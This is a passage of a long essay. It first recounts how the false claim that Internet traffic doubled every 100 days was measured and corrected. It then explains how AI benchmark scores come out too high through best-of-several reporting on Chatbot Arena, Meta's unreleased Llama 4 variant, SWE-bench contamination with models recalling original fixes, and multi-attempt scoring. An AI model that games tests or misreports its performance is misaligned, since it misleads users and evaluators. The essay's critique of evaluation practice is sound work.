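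Kennard used the figure to defend the FCC's record. In the speech, he credited the 1996 Act with speeding up the Internet's growth, and praised the Commission for having "wisely withheld regulation of most advanced services" and for not applying old telephone rules to Internet access over cable. This made the FCC an interested party as well, since faster growth made its own policy look better. Its case would have been much weaker with the real numbers. Traffic grew at the same rate before the spurt of 1995 and 1996 as after it, and the spurt came too early for networks built under the Act to explain much of it. One could still argue that a much larger Internet needed the Act's new investment just to keep doubling, but Kennard claimed much more than that.

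The figure's closest link to a regulatory proceeding is a review of high-speed networks that the FCC opened in 1998. In *Bandwidth and Section 706 of the Telecommunication Act of 1996*, Kennard justified the review by saying that the "explosion" of Internet and data traffic called for new kinds of networks. But Congress had required the review in the Act, so the FCC would have had to hold it however fast traffic was growing.

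The figure may have done more harm by making officials feel they knew enough. An agency that believed demand was outrunning supply had little reason to ask carriers for traffic data or to worry about how many networks they were building. In 2000 the FCC's staff presented the expected 140-fold growth in undersea capacity as the industry's response to demand, when they could have seen it as a warning of overbuilding.

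### How much the figure caused

Odlyzko told Dreazen the doubling was "the myth that justified all of the other excesses of the dot-com era". Hundt, who had repeated the figure in print two years earlier, now said the markets had believed it completely and there was "no way there was enough traffic to justify all of these huge networks". Kevin Werbach, another former FCC official, thought people were looking for a scapegoat. He compared this to blaming the man with the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters, and said nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks.

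Part of the glut came from better optics and would have appeared even if companies had dug far less. *The Economist*, as quoted by TaoSecurity, credits Odlyzko with estimates of how much fibre and equipment improved in the four years from the start of 1998. The table compares these estimates with how much traffic would have grown at each of the two growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth over four years |
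|---|---|
| Fibre in the ground | 5-fold |
| Capacity of each strand, from better equipment at its ends | 100-fold |
| Total potential capacity | 500-fold |
| Traffic, if it doubles every year | 16-fold |
| Traffic, if it doubles every 100 days | about 25,000-fold |

According to the same passage, demand only quadrupled. That does not fit a yearly doubling of Internet traffic, though the demand figure may include telephone calls, which grew slowly. Either way, the new equipment alone could have raised the capacity of the old fibre far beyond what anyone needed. Without that equipment, five times as much fibre would have been too little for 16 times as much traffic. The builders' worst error was arguably underestimating how much each strand would soon carry, which had nothing to do with UUNET's figure.

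The table also shows that nobody built for a doubling every 100 days. Even 500-fold growth is a small fraction of what that rate implies. Executives may never have really believed the figure. They could equally have believed it and thought they could not build too much, as Crowe argued to analysts. On that view, companies did not use the figure to decide how much fibre to lay, but it removed their reason to stop.

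Werbach is right that the companies chose to build redundant networks, but the false growth rate made that reckless choice look safe to them and to their lenders. If a market grows 12.6-fold in a year, twelve equal rivals can divide it and each will end the year carrying slightly more traffic than the whole market carried at the start. If it only doubles, each will carry a sixth of the original traffic, and most of them will be in trouble.

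Cheap capital is the strongest rival explanation. Companies could act on the figure only because investors were eager to fund them, and Dreazen notes that bankers and analysts earned a great deal by helping to raise the money. Investors funded businesses that had little to do with backbone traffic just as eagerly. The FCC's staff calculated that companies invested about $25 billion more in 1999 than in 1995, including spending on mobile, cable and local telephone networks. The staff cited competition with established carriers and better service as reasons, along with growing voice and data traffic. A new local carrier trying to win telephone customers from a former monopoly could fail however fast Internet traffic grew.

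Odlyzko suspects that the figure also fed the wider boom in technology shares, because if the Internet grows 16-fold a year, the first company in any line of business may seem unbeatable, and being first may seem worth any price. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how many investors reasoned this way.

Eager investors may also create a demand for such figures. Odlyzko's *High-tech bubbles, technology diffusion, and how to prepare for the next techno-mania* compares the telecom boom with the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, when promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate the business of a planned line. The railwayman Edward Watkin told a story in 1868 about one who counted the sheep at a Wiltshire market on the day of a fair and assumed that as many would travel every day of the year. He then doubled or trebled the result to allow for development, and calculated that sheep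 alone would pay investors 15 percent. Odlyzko cautions that the evidence on traffic takers is ambiguous. But if eager investors can get a figure this easily, those in the telecom boom would probably have found another without UUNET.

*Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (Odlyzko, 2010) names gullibility as the principal cause of such episodes, and says that business and technology leaders had become unable "to distinguish 2 from 10". The usual explanation is corruption, and Odlyzko quotes a remark that people in a position to notice "were paid a lot not to notice", but he thinks this is not enough, since the Railway Mania went ahead even though *The Times*, *The Economist* and a member of Parliament opposed it. His own inquiry that summer suggests that gullibility is too simple a diagnosis. The WorldNet managers fit it,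 but Genuity's managers knew the right number and kept it to themselves for a sound commercial reason.

At most, the evidence supports calling the figure a contributing cause. It probably mattered most for the long-haul carriers, which argued to investors that traffic would fill their fibre. Nobody can say how much of the $150 billion investors would have held back if they had known the true rate, because that rate was also extraordinary and money was easy to raise.

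Odlyzko also blames the figure for a technical mistake. Engineers who expected a permanent shortage of capacity worked on ways to ration it, such as charging to give some traffic priority. He thinks users wanted fast responses, which a carrier can provide more simply by keeping its links lightly loaded.

He grants that the figure did some good. In the mid-1990s, while it was still roughly true, it pushed equipment makers and local telephone companies to work faster. Later it helped convince people that the old planning methods no longer applied. The true growth rate should have been enough to convince them. Owners of undersea cables were still selling capacity on 25-year contracts, and a customer whose traffic doubles every year needs eight times as much capacity after three years.

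## How researchers measured real Internet traffic and corrected the figure

In early 1998 two researchers at AT&T's laboratory, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, worked out that Internet traffic was doubling only about once a year. They published the result on 5 October 1998 in *First Monday*, an online journal. Coffman, a physicist, worked on optical networks, and Odlyzko headed the mathematics and cryptography department.

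AT&T competed with WorldCom in long-distance calls and Internet service. A lower growth rate made WorldCom's claims look worse and AT&T's market share look better, so by a strict standard this was not independent measurement. But the result also contradicted what AT&T's WorldNet was telling customers, and Coffman and Odlyzko showed most of their sources and their arithmetic, so sceptics could redo it.

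### Estimating traffic without the carriers' data

Coffman and Odlyzko counted only the bytes that crossed long-distance public backbones in the United States. They left out local lines, government networks and research networks. The carriers released few details, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated December 1997 traffic in several ways and compared the results.

The researchers first estimated traffic from homes. About 20 million American accounts connected to the Internet by modem for an average of 25 hours a month, and downloaded about 5 kilobits per second while connected. That comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so they had to generate at least as much traffic, which brought the total to at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

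Coffman and Odlyzko next used the public exchange points, which still published statistics. The five largest together carried about 4 gigabits per second, or 1,200 terabytes a month. The researchers had to guess how much traffic bypassed these points, and assumed that half of all traffic never left its own provider's network and that 40 percent of the rest crossed private connections. On those assumptions, the public points carried 30 percent of the total (0.5 × 0.6), so the whole backbone carried about 4,000 terabytes a month (1,200 ÷ 0.3).

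MCI, which WorldCom had not yet bought, reported carrying 170 terabytes a week in December 1997, or about 740 a month. It was usually thought to carry 20 to 30 percent of backbone traffic, which gives another estimate of the total, 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

The 30 percent share of traffic assigned to the public exchange points is the least certain number here. Applied to mid-1996, the same share gives 1,800 terabytes a month, more than the 1,500 that Coffman and Odlyzko give for December 1996, and traffic surely did not fall that autumn. The public points probably carried a larger share in 1996, before the big carriers moved to private connections.

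The estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of total traffic. MCI reported 250 terabytes a month in mid-1996 and 740 eighteen months later, so its traffic almost exactly doubled each year, and calculating this requires no guess about market shares. MCI had a stake in the figures, but it had little reason to understate its growth. Estimated traffic on the Internet as a whole grew from 1,500 terabytes to between 2,500 and 4,000, an increase of 67 to 167 percent. That is close to the range of 70 to 150 percent that Coffman and Odlyzko called "doubling", and far slower than doubling every 100 days.

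Coffman and Odlyzko also estimated capacity, using published maps and lists to express each backbone's links as an equivalent number of T3 lines, which carry 45 megabits per second. They found about 2,100 T3 equivalents on 35 commercial backbones at the end of 1997, up from 400 or 500 in mid-1996, so capacity was growing roughly threefold a year. UUNET alone went from fewer than 50 to about 400. Coffman and Odlyzko thought that carriers, which had to order T3s nearly a year ahead, might have expected the growth of 1995 and 1996 to continue. Carriers may also have been responding to complaints about congestion, or buying fast links to impress business customers.

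The 2,100 lines had a combined speed of 190 gigabits per second, but a typical packet crossed about 2.5 of them on its way, so the useful capacity was about 75 gigabits per second. At full use, the backbones could have carried about 25,000 terabytes in a month. They actually carried 10 to 16 percent of that, so an estimate that treated capacity as traffic would have been six to ten times too high.

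Coffman and Odlyzko also surveyed telephone calls and companies' private lines, and found that the Internet was still small. In a later talk, *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko put the Internet at 10 percent of American long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997, growing 100 percent a year. Private lines and similar data services had 45 percent, growing 40 percent a year, and voice had 45 percent, growing 10 percent. At those rates, the three would grow in four years to 1.6, 1.7 and 0.7 times the original total, which adds up to 4. Demand for fibre could therefore only quadruple while Internet traffic grew 16-fold. According to Odlyzko, the industry's two fundamental mistakes were getting the Internet's growth rate wrong and applying that rate to the entire network.

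### Testing the claim against what users could send

A *bounding check* tests whether a claimed figure would break a known limit. Odlyzko ran one on Internet traffic without needing data from the carriers. He started with the last good measurement, about 15 terabytes a month on the National Science Foundation's backbone at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would multiply that by 16^6, or almost 17 million, giving about 250 million terabytes a month at the end of 2000.

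Odlyzko then divided this among 500 million users, a generous count for the whole world. Each would have had half a terabyte a month, which is 4 trillion bits. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the average user would have been sending or receiving

4,000,000,000,000 ÷ 2,600,000 ≈ 1.5 million bits per second,

day and night. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second. They were typically online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, or some 200 when spread over the whole day. The claim was therefore too high by a factor of more than 7,000. Most companies could not have managed it either, because 1.5 million bits per second was the top speed of the line that a whole company typically shared.

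The same sum works for the other versions of the claim.

| Doubling time from the end of 1994 | Traffic at the end of 2000 (terabytes a month) | Average per user, around the clock (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 250 million | 1,500,000 |
| 100 days | 59 million | 360,000 |
| 4 months | 3.9 million | 24,000 |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic | 20,000–35,000 | 120–220 |

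Coffman and Odlyzko called the traffic volumes implied by a four-month doubling only slightly less absurd than those implied by a three-month doubling. That is too strong, because the four-month volumes are 64 times smaller. Divided among 500 million users worldwide, they come to 24,000 bits per second per user, which a modem could carry, so by this measure the four-month claim fails only because people did not use their modems at full speed all day. Dividing by the 150 million American users is fairer for American traffic, and gives about 81,000 bits per second per user, which is faster than any modem of the time.

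A check like this can rule out a growth rate sustained over six years, but it cannot determine the actual rate and is weak evidence against a short burst of growth. It would still have ruled out doubling every 100 days well before 2000. Traffic growing at that rate from the end of 1994 would have reached about 30,000 terabytes a month by the end of 1997, more than the 25,000 the backbones could have carried with every link full. Coffman and Odlyzko had the numbers for this comparison by April 1998, the month of the Commerce Department's report, but did not include it in their paper.

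Odlyzko ran a similar check on capacity. The backbone of 1994 amounted to about two T3 lines from coast to coast, or 90 megabits per second. Multiplying that by 17 million gives 600,000 links of 2.5 gigabits per second, more than the country's fibre could have held. He also tested O'Dell's milder claim that UUNET's capacity grew eightfold a year. In March 2001, UUNET claimed on its website to have enough OC-12 circuits to circle the earth ten times, about 250,000 miles. Working backwards at eightfold a year, Odlyzko calculated that UUNET would have had an eighth of a mile at the end of 1994, but he counted seven years of growth instead of six. The correct answer is about one mile, equal in capacity to some 400 miles of the slower lines then in use. The claim still fails, because that would not have been enough to connect New York to Chicago.

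### Networks that published their traffic

Odlyzko had a long record of both traffic and capacity for the SWITCH link between Switzerland and the United States, which the American carriers did not provide for their networks. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link grew 88 percent a year, or about 20-fold in total, while capacity grew 165 percent a year, or about 100-fold. As a result, the link was about a fifth as full at the end of the period as at the start.

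The record can also be used to check the industry's belief that users would immediately fill any new capacity. At the end of 1998, the link was so congested that it lost more than 20 percent of its packets at peak times. SWITCH then tripled the capacity from 8 to 24 megabits per second. Traffic rose 42 percent between November and January, an unusually large jump, and then returned to its normal growth. In the second half of 2000, SWITCH raised the capacity from 64 to 310 megabits per second in two steps. Traffic growth hardly changed, although traffic should have surged if a lack of capacity had been holding it back.

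Traffic grew at similar rates at other institutions. Traffic into the University of Waterloo in Canada grew 54-fold between March 1993 and March 1998, or about 2.2-fold a year. Telstra, the main Australian carrier, reported that its Internet traffic almost exactly doubled each year from November 1997 to November 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko thought universities were worth studying because they already had fast connections and tended to try new software first. Abilene, a very fast network linking American universities, was using only about 4 percent of its capacity in April 2001.

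But traffic on university and research networks can differ from traffic elsewhere. Odlyzko's later talk *The Exaflood* gives the longest reliable traffic series available, from ESnet, which serves American energy research laboratories. ESnet accepted 2.82 terabytes in June 1995 and 2.81 in June 1996, during the fastest growth the Internet ever had. That growth came largely from new home users, whom research networks do not serve. Steady growth at universities therefore could not show that the whole Internet was growing steadily, and the estimate for the late 1990s depends more on data from MCI, the exchange points and carriers such as Telstra.

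Traffic at exchange points, by contrast, could overstate growth. Traffic at LINX, the London exchange, grew three- to fourfold in the year to March 2000, but the number of member companies also rose by about two thirds. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic per member grew around 120 percent. Much of the exchange's growth came from providers that moved traffic there from elsewhere.

### Other estimates and the dispute with Lawrence Roberts

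By early 2001 other analysts were also publishing lower growth rates. The telecom consultancy RHK estimated about 200 percent a year. According to Odlyzko, a joint study by the investment bank J.P. Morgan and the consultancy McKinsey concluded that traffic was growing by close to 100 percent a year. The study relied partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work, so it was not fully independent confirmation. Caslon's *Traffic and Access*, an Australian reference page, instead says the study forecast that growth would fall from 200 or 300 percent to 60 percent by 2005. Someone may have made the common mistake of writing a doubling as 200 percent growth.

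In August 2001 Lawrence Roberts announced a much higher figure for traffic growth, fourfold a year. Roberts had led the team that built the ARPANET, the Internet's ancestor, and was now chief technology officer of Caspian Networks, a start-up that designed equipment for carriers. Lightwave's *Internet still growing dramatically, says Caspian Networks' CTO* (2001) reports that his team reached this figure by signing non-disclosure agreements with what it called the top 19 carriers, asking each for its traffic, and taking samples in April 2000, October 2000 and April 2001. Roberts, whose company stood to gain if carriers built more capacity, warned that they would soon have to start building again.

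Roberts also told a conference in Dublin that estimates from carriers such as UUNET and AT&T were "basically wrong", according to The Irish Times' *First accurate data-based assessment suggests Net booming*. The criticism was partly fair, because Roberts had data from inside the carriers and Coffman and Odlyzko had mostly worked without it. But nobody else could examine that data.

Odlyzko replied point by point in *Comments on the Larry Roberts and Caspian Networks study of Internet traffic*. He objected that no carrier had publicly vouched for the numbers, and he suspected that some of them measured capacity rather than traffic. Roberts also used the 95th percentile, the level that traffic on a link exceeds only 5 percent of the time. A link with an average load of 6 percent could have a 95th percentile anywhere from about 1 percent to 100 percent. On large backbone links, the 95th percentile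 was usually about 1.5 times the average, so using it probably affected Roberts's estimate of traffic volume more than his estimate of the growth rate.

The better objections came from Roberts's own slides. He estimated that prices were halving each year while traffic quadrupled, so revenue should have doubled, but carriers' Internet revenue from business customers was growing 30 to 50 percent. Another slide showed traffic growing from 20 bits per second in 1970 to 300 million in 1995, or 1.94-fold a year. Roberts now put growth before 2000 at 2.8-fold a year, although he had written in January 2000 that the annual rate had been fourfold since 1998.

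Roberts's data also conflicted with the best measurements available. When WorldCom tried to buy Sprint, antitrust officials collected precise traffic data from the carriers. UUNET's 37 percent share came from a study of February 2000 traffic, according to the government's complaint, which Cybertelecom (2016) quotes. Sprint was second with 16 percent. Roberts found that the largest carrier had only 14 percent and that three others had about 12 percent each, as eWeek reported. The two studies defined traffic differently, but that hardly explains the gap. If both were right, UUNET's traffic would have grown by only about half in a little over a year while the market quadrupled.

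Officials published the shares but not the underlying traffic figures, which Odlyzko thought were probably the best available. The study covered only one month, so it could not have given a growth rate by itself. Comparing its figures with the 15 terabytes of 1994 would have shown that traffic had grown about a thousandfold, while doubling every 100 days would have required growth of several hundred thousandfold. The government was collecting these figures in the same month that the FCC's chairman told the National Press Club that traffic doubled every 100 days.

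Odlyzko conceded that Roberts could still be right. Internet traffic used so little of the installed fibre that it could quadruple without reaching any physical limit, so comparing traffic with capacity could not settle the question. Odlyzko proposed watching carriers' revenue for a year or two, since fourfold traffic growth would soon raise it sharply, but no such increase came. By February 2003, RHK estimated that traffic had doubled in 2001 and grown 85 percent in 2002, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). RHK and Odlyzko then roughly agreed about growth but still disagreed about the level of traffic, which RHK put at about 500 gigabits per second for North America and Odlyzko put at about 300 for the United States.

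### The Minnesota studies

Odlyzko had moved to the University of Minnesota by then, and later ran the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies (MINTS) there. According to *MINTS* (2009), the project aimed to help people avoid both a shortage of capacity and another round of wasteful building. Forecasts of traffic growth still ranged from 50 to 500 percent a year, and one trade publication had overstated current traffic about a thousandfold.

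MINTS collected traffic figures from more than 100 networks and exchanges that made them public. In mid-2008, when many people claimed that traffic growth was speeding up, Odlyzko concluded that it was slowing, according to Data Center Knowledge. The equipment maker Cisco gave lower growth rates in its white papers than its executives did in speeches.

Public sources leave out much of the traffic that large networks exchange privately, so MINTS could have missed growth there. An argument in the comments on an article by the network engineer Bennett (2008) shows how hard the estimate was to check. One commenter defended Odlyzko by saying that Switch and Data, a company that ran exchange points, also put global growth at 65 percent. Bennett replied that the company could see only its own traffic and had taken the global number from Odlyzko. If Bennett was right, the correct figure was now spreading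 as the false one had, because people mistook repetition for independent confirmation.

MINTS also showed that Coffman and Odlyzko's forecast was wrong, though their measurements held up much better. In 1998 they saw no reason to expect a slowdown within ten years, and they later proposed yearly doubling as a kind of Moore's Law for data, after the rule of thumb that computer chips improve steadily. Growth fell below their range well before the ten years were up. In *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, Odlyzko (2017) describes a long decline in growth that was still going on.

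### Why the correction took so long

Coffman and Odlyzko organised their 1998 paper around the size of the Internet compared with the telephone network. They addressed the Commerce Department's figure only in a short paragraph and an endnote, which pointed out that Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996. The paper's most striking prediction was that data would overtake voice around 2002, so a telecom investor could easily have read it as good news.

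The evidence was also thinner in 1998 than it looks now. Coffman and Odlyzko had little more than a year of data after the spurt, and they said growth could exceed 100 percent again. An investor could reasonably have treated 1997 as a pause. Coffman and Odlyzko did not publish a fuller study until the summer of 2000, and Odlyzko's article on the "myth" of Internet growth reached engineers that November, when telecom shares were already falling.

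Meanwhile, MCI stopped publishing its traffic data after WorldCom bought it, and the American exchange points stopped releasing statistics or released less reliable ones. By 2001, AboveNet was the only large American provider with detailed public traffic figures. Coffman and Odlyzko knew how fast AT&T's traffic was growing, but they did not have permission to disclose the rate until a company spokesperson revealed in 2001 that traffic was roughly tripling each year. Engineers at other carriers could have supported the estimate but did not speak publicly.

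Even people at WorldCom had the right number. In November 1997, Vint Cerf, then at MCI, said MCI's traffic was growing about 100 percent a year. Caslon quotes him in 2001, when he was at WorldCom, doubting that Internet traffic had ever grown by 300 to 400 percent and suggesting 80 to 100 percent. A year later, he defended WorldCom's figure as an honest description of demand.

But secrecy does not explain why so few people did the modem calculation, which needed only public numbers. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in 2001 that the evidence had always been plentiful but nobody had been interested in looking. During the boom, a company lost little by believing the high figure and could use it to raise money. Opinion began to change in early 2001, after capital had become scarce and managers had started asking for detailed reasons before they paid for more network capacity. Yet in June 2001, analysts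 at the bank CIBC wrote on the title page of a report that traffic was "still doubling every 100 days", while their own charts showed it slightly more than doubling each year.

Some people then overcorrected. Several analysts blamed the crash on a sudden slowdown in traffic growth, and the head of Nortel, a large equipment maker, claimed that traffic itself had fallen. Odlyzko and Roberts disagreed about how fast traffic was growing, but neither saw any sign of a serious slowdown.

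## How AI capability scores come out too high

AI capability has no common unit, unlike Internet traffic, which researchers tried to count in bytes even when their estimates differed. Developers mostly report capability as benchmark scores, which depend on the tasks, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and how the results are graded. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

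Developers have little reason to look for errors that make their models' scores too high, so these errors are more likely to go uncorrected than errors that make scores too low. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis corrected a grading rule that had made scores too low, and began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The overall score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

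### Reporting the best of several results

Every benchmark score contains some luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores are normally distributed around the true level with standard deviation s. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be too high. Each score has about a 93 percent chance of being less than 1.5s above the true level. The chance that all ten are is 0.933^10, or about 50 percent, so about half the time the highest score is at least 1.5s too high. The average excess is 1.54s, and it grows with the number of versions, but more and more slowly.

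| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess if s is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 22 |

The best-known dispute over inflated scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with a statistical method also used to rate players of games. On this scale, a model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64 percent.

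Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million contests among 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, they also collected contests from the site to find unreleased models under code names, and asked each of these models who had made it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. Developers could see the results of these private tests and didn't have to publish them.

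The researchers then submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but selecting the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the scores differ only by noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they were the usual 95 percent intervals, s was about 10 points, and the last column of the table applies.

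The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its results inconsistently. Their summary of the results gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a standard deviation of 65 points, far more than voting noise can produce. LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. For equally good variants, the inflation is therefore probably between 10 and 25 points, enough to move a model several places in a crowded ranking but not to make a weak model look like a leading one.

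Variants are rarely equally good. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, the scores were 38 points apart. Part of such a gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and LMArena argued that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best version. That defence is fair if the developer releases the winning version and Arena's voters want what other users want. But testing several versions is less fair to a competitor who submits only one, because a weaker family of models can then outrank a stronger one.

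Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 than for OpenAI or xAI, and pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024.

Singh and colleagues also argued that big developers could train on the questions Arena's users asked, since Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's final training from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on 500 Arena questions, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that another AI model had judged the 500 questions, so the result is weak evidence of how humans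 would vote. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can get better at one benchmark without getting better in general.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second, for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick that it did not release. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, The Decoder reported, though the differences between many of the models were small. The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted the scores for style. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

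Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his statement is weak evidence of what the team intended. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions.

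Two rules would prevent most of this. One is to score the released model on fresh votes. If a model is selected for its score on 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 new ones, the bias in its overall score roughly halves, and if only the new votes count, the bias disappears. The other, proposed by Singh and colleagues, is to publish the result of every variant tested and limit developers to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted part of the first rule. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps a score from private testing "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in, and requires a developer that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. Developers may still test many variants and withdraw the ones that do badly, without publicly disclosing how many they tested.

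### Tasks that models have seen, and tasks that are broken

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks drawn from 12 public software projects. Each task gives the model a written report of a fault that a programmer has since fixed, along with the code from before the fix. The model must write its own fix, which has to pass all of a set of hidden tests that check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

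SWE-bench came out in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified by having engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks and remove the faulty ones, but it abandoned that version in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for fixes to different bugs.

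Flaws like these make scores too low by failing correct answers, but they also favor a model that has memorized the original fix. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

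The audit found 82 flawed tasks (59.4 percent of 138), about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers should have trouble scoring above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about the same as the six-point improvement in the best score over the previous six months. That improvement was therefore too small to demonstrate real progress, though the comparison does not prove that contamination caused it.

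OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check for leaks. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its own model did no better than theirs.

Other researchers have found similar signs. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), each model saw only a task's identifier and a few hints about the fault, without any of the code. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18 percent. The lower figure matters more because a model can name the right file by guessing well. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models in an earlier study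 by Liang and colleagues named the correct file up to 76 percent of the time on the benchmark, but also up to 53 percent of the time on outside material.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which had shown fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI later reported that the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, says OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, on 8 July 2026, after finding about 30 percent of the tasks broken. If so, a model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would have scored about 70 percent, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

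Anthropic kept using these benchmarks, but *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that for its model Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded tasks the model seemed to have memorised from its headline scores. This screening is better than ignoring the problem, but the developer decides which tasks to drop, and its score then covers a different set of tasks from its competitors' scores. *SWE Atlas*, a new coding benchmark, compares successful answers with the original programmers' code and finds little verbatim copying. This check is useful, though a model can remember the idea of a fix and still write different code.

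The surest protection is an unpublished set of tasks kept by someone who does not build models. Developers who use public tasks should report the score with and without the suspect ones. The benchmark's maker should also audit the tasks that models pass, because auditing only failures, as OpenAI did with the 138 tasks, mostly finds errors that make scores too low.

### Extra attempts and computing time

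A model that gets several attempts at each task will solve more of them. If it has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, allowing five attempts raises its expected score to 83 percent. But the gain depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose the model instead solves half the tasks 60 percent of the time and can never solve the rest. Its expected score on one attempt is again 30 percent, but five attempts raise it only to 49 percent. With enough attempts, a model can score well even on tasks it rarely solves. If it solves a task one time in twenty, it has a 96 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

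When a test gives a model several attempts and counts any success, whether the score is inflated depends on how someone picks out the successful attempt. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a model five times and keep the version that passes, so the ability is real, though at five times the price. If picking the right attempt requires the benchmark's hidden answers, customers can't do it, and the score overstates what they would get. Longer reasoning also uses more computing time, but it produces a single answer, so customers get the benefit as long as the product lets the model reason as long as it did in the test.

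A model's score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort a tester puts into getting its best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. Reiter (2025), a specialist in language generation, reports in a blog post that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's model o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of adjusting the benchmark to make its model look better, but allows that the changes could perhaps be justified. Another possible explanation is that a developer knows how to get good work out of its own model, while an outsider's set-up may suit it badly. Both scores can be correct for their own conditions, but neither is comparable with a competitor's score from a third set-up.

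To make scores comparable, developers should state the number of attempts, how they chose among them, the tools the model used and the cost per task. Anyone ranking models should test them all under the same limits, ideally at several budgets, so that readers can see whether a lead comes from the model or from the spending.

Evaluators should be equally open about their automatic graders. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* disclosed that the rules behind one of its scores for AI agents had sometimes flagged correct actions as failures and missed real errors. Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge and explained the change publicly so that readers would not mistake its effect on scores for a change in the models.

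### What a high score leaves out

Even an honest score on sound, unseen tasks measures performance only on those tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model does long work with real consequences. The limits of Arena, one such ranking, support this. Singh and colleagues note that Arena capped questions at 12,000 characters, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

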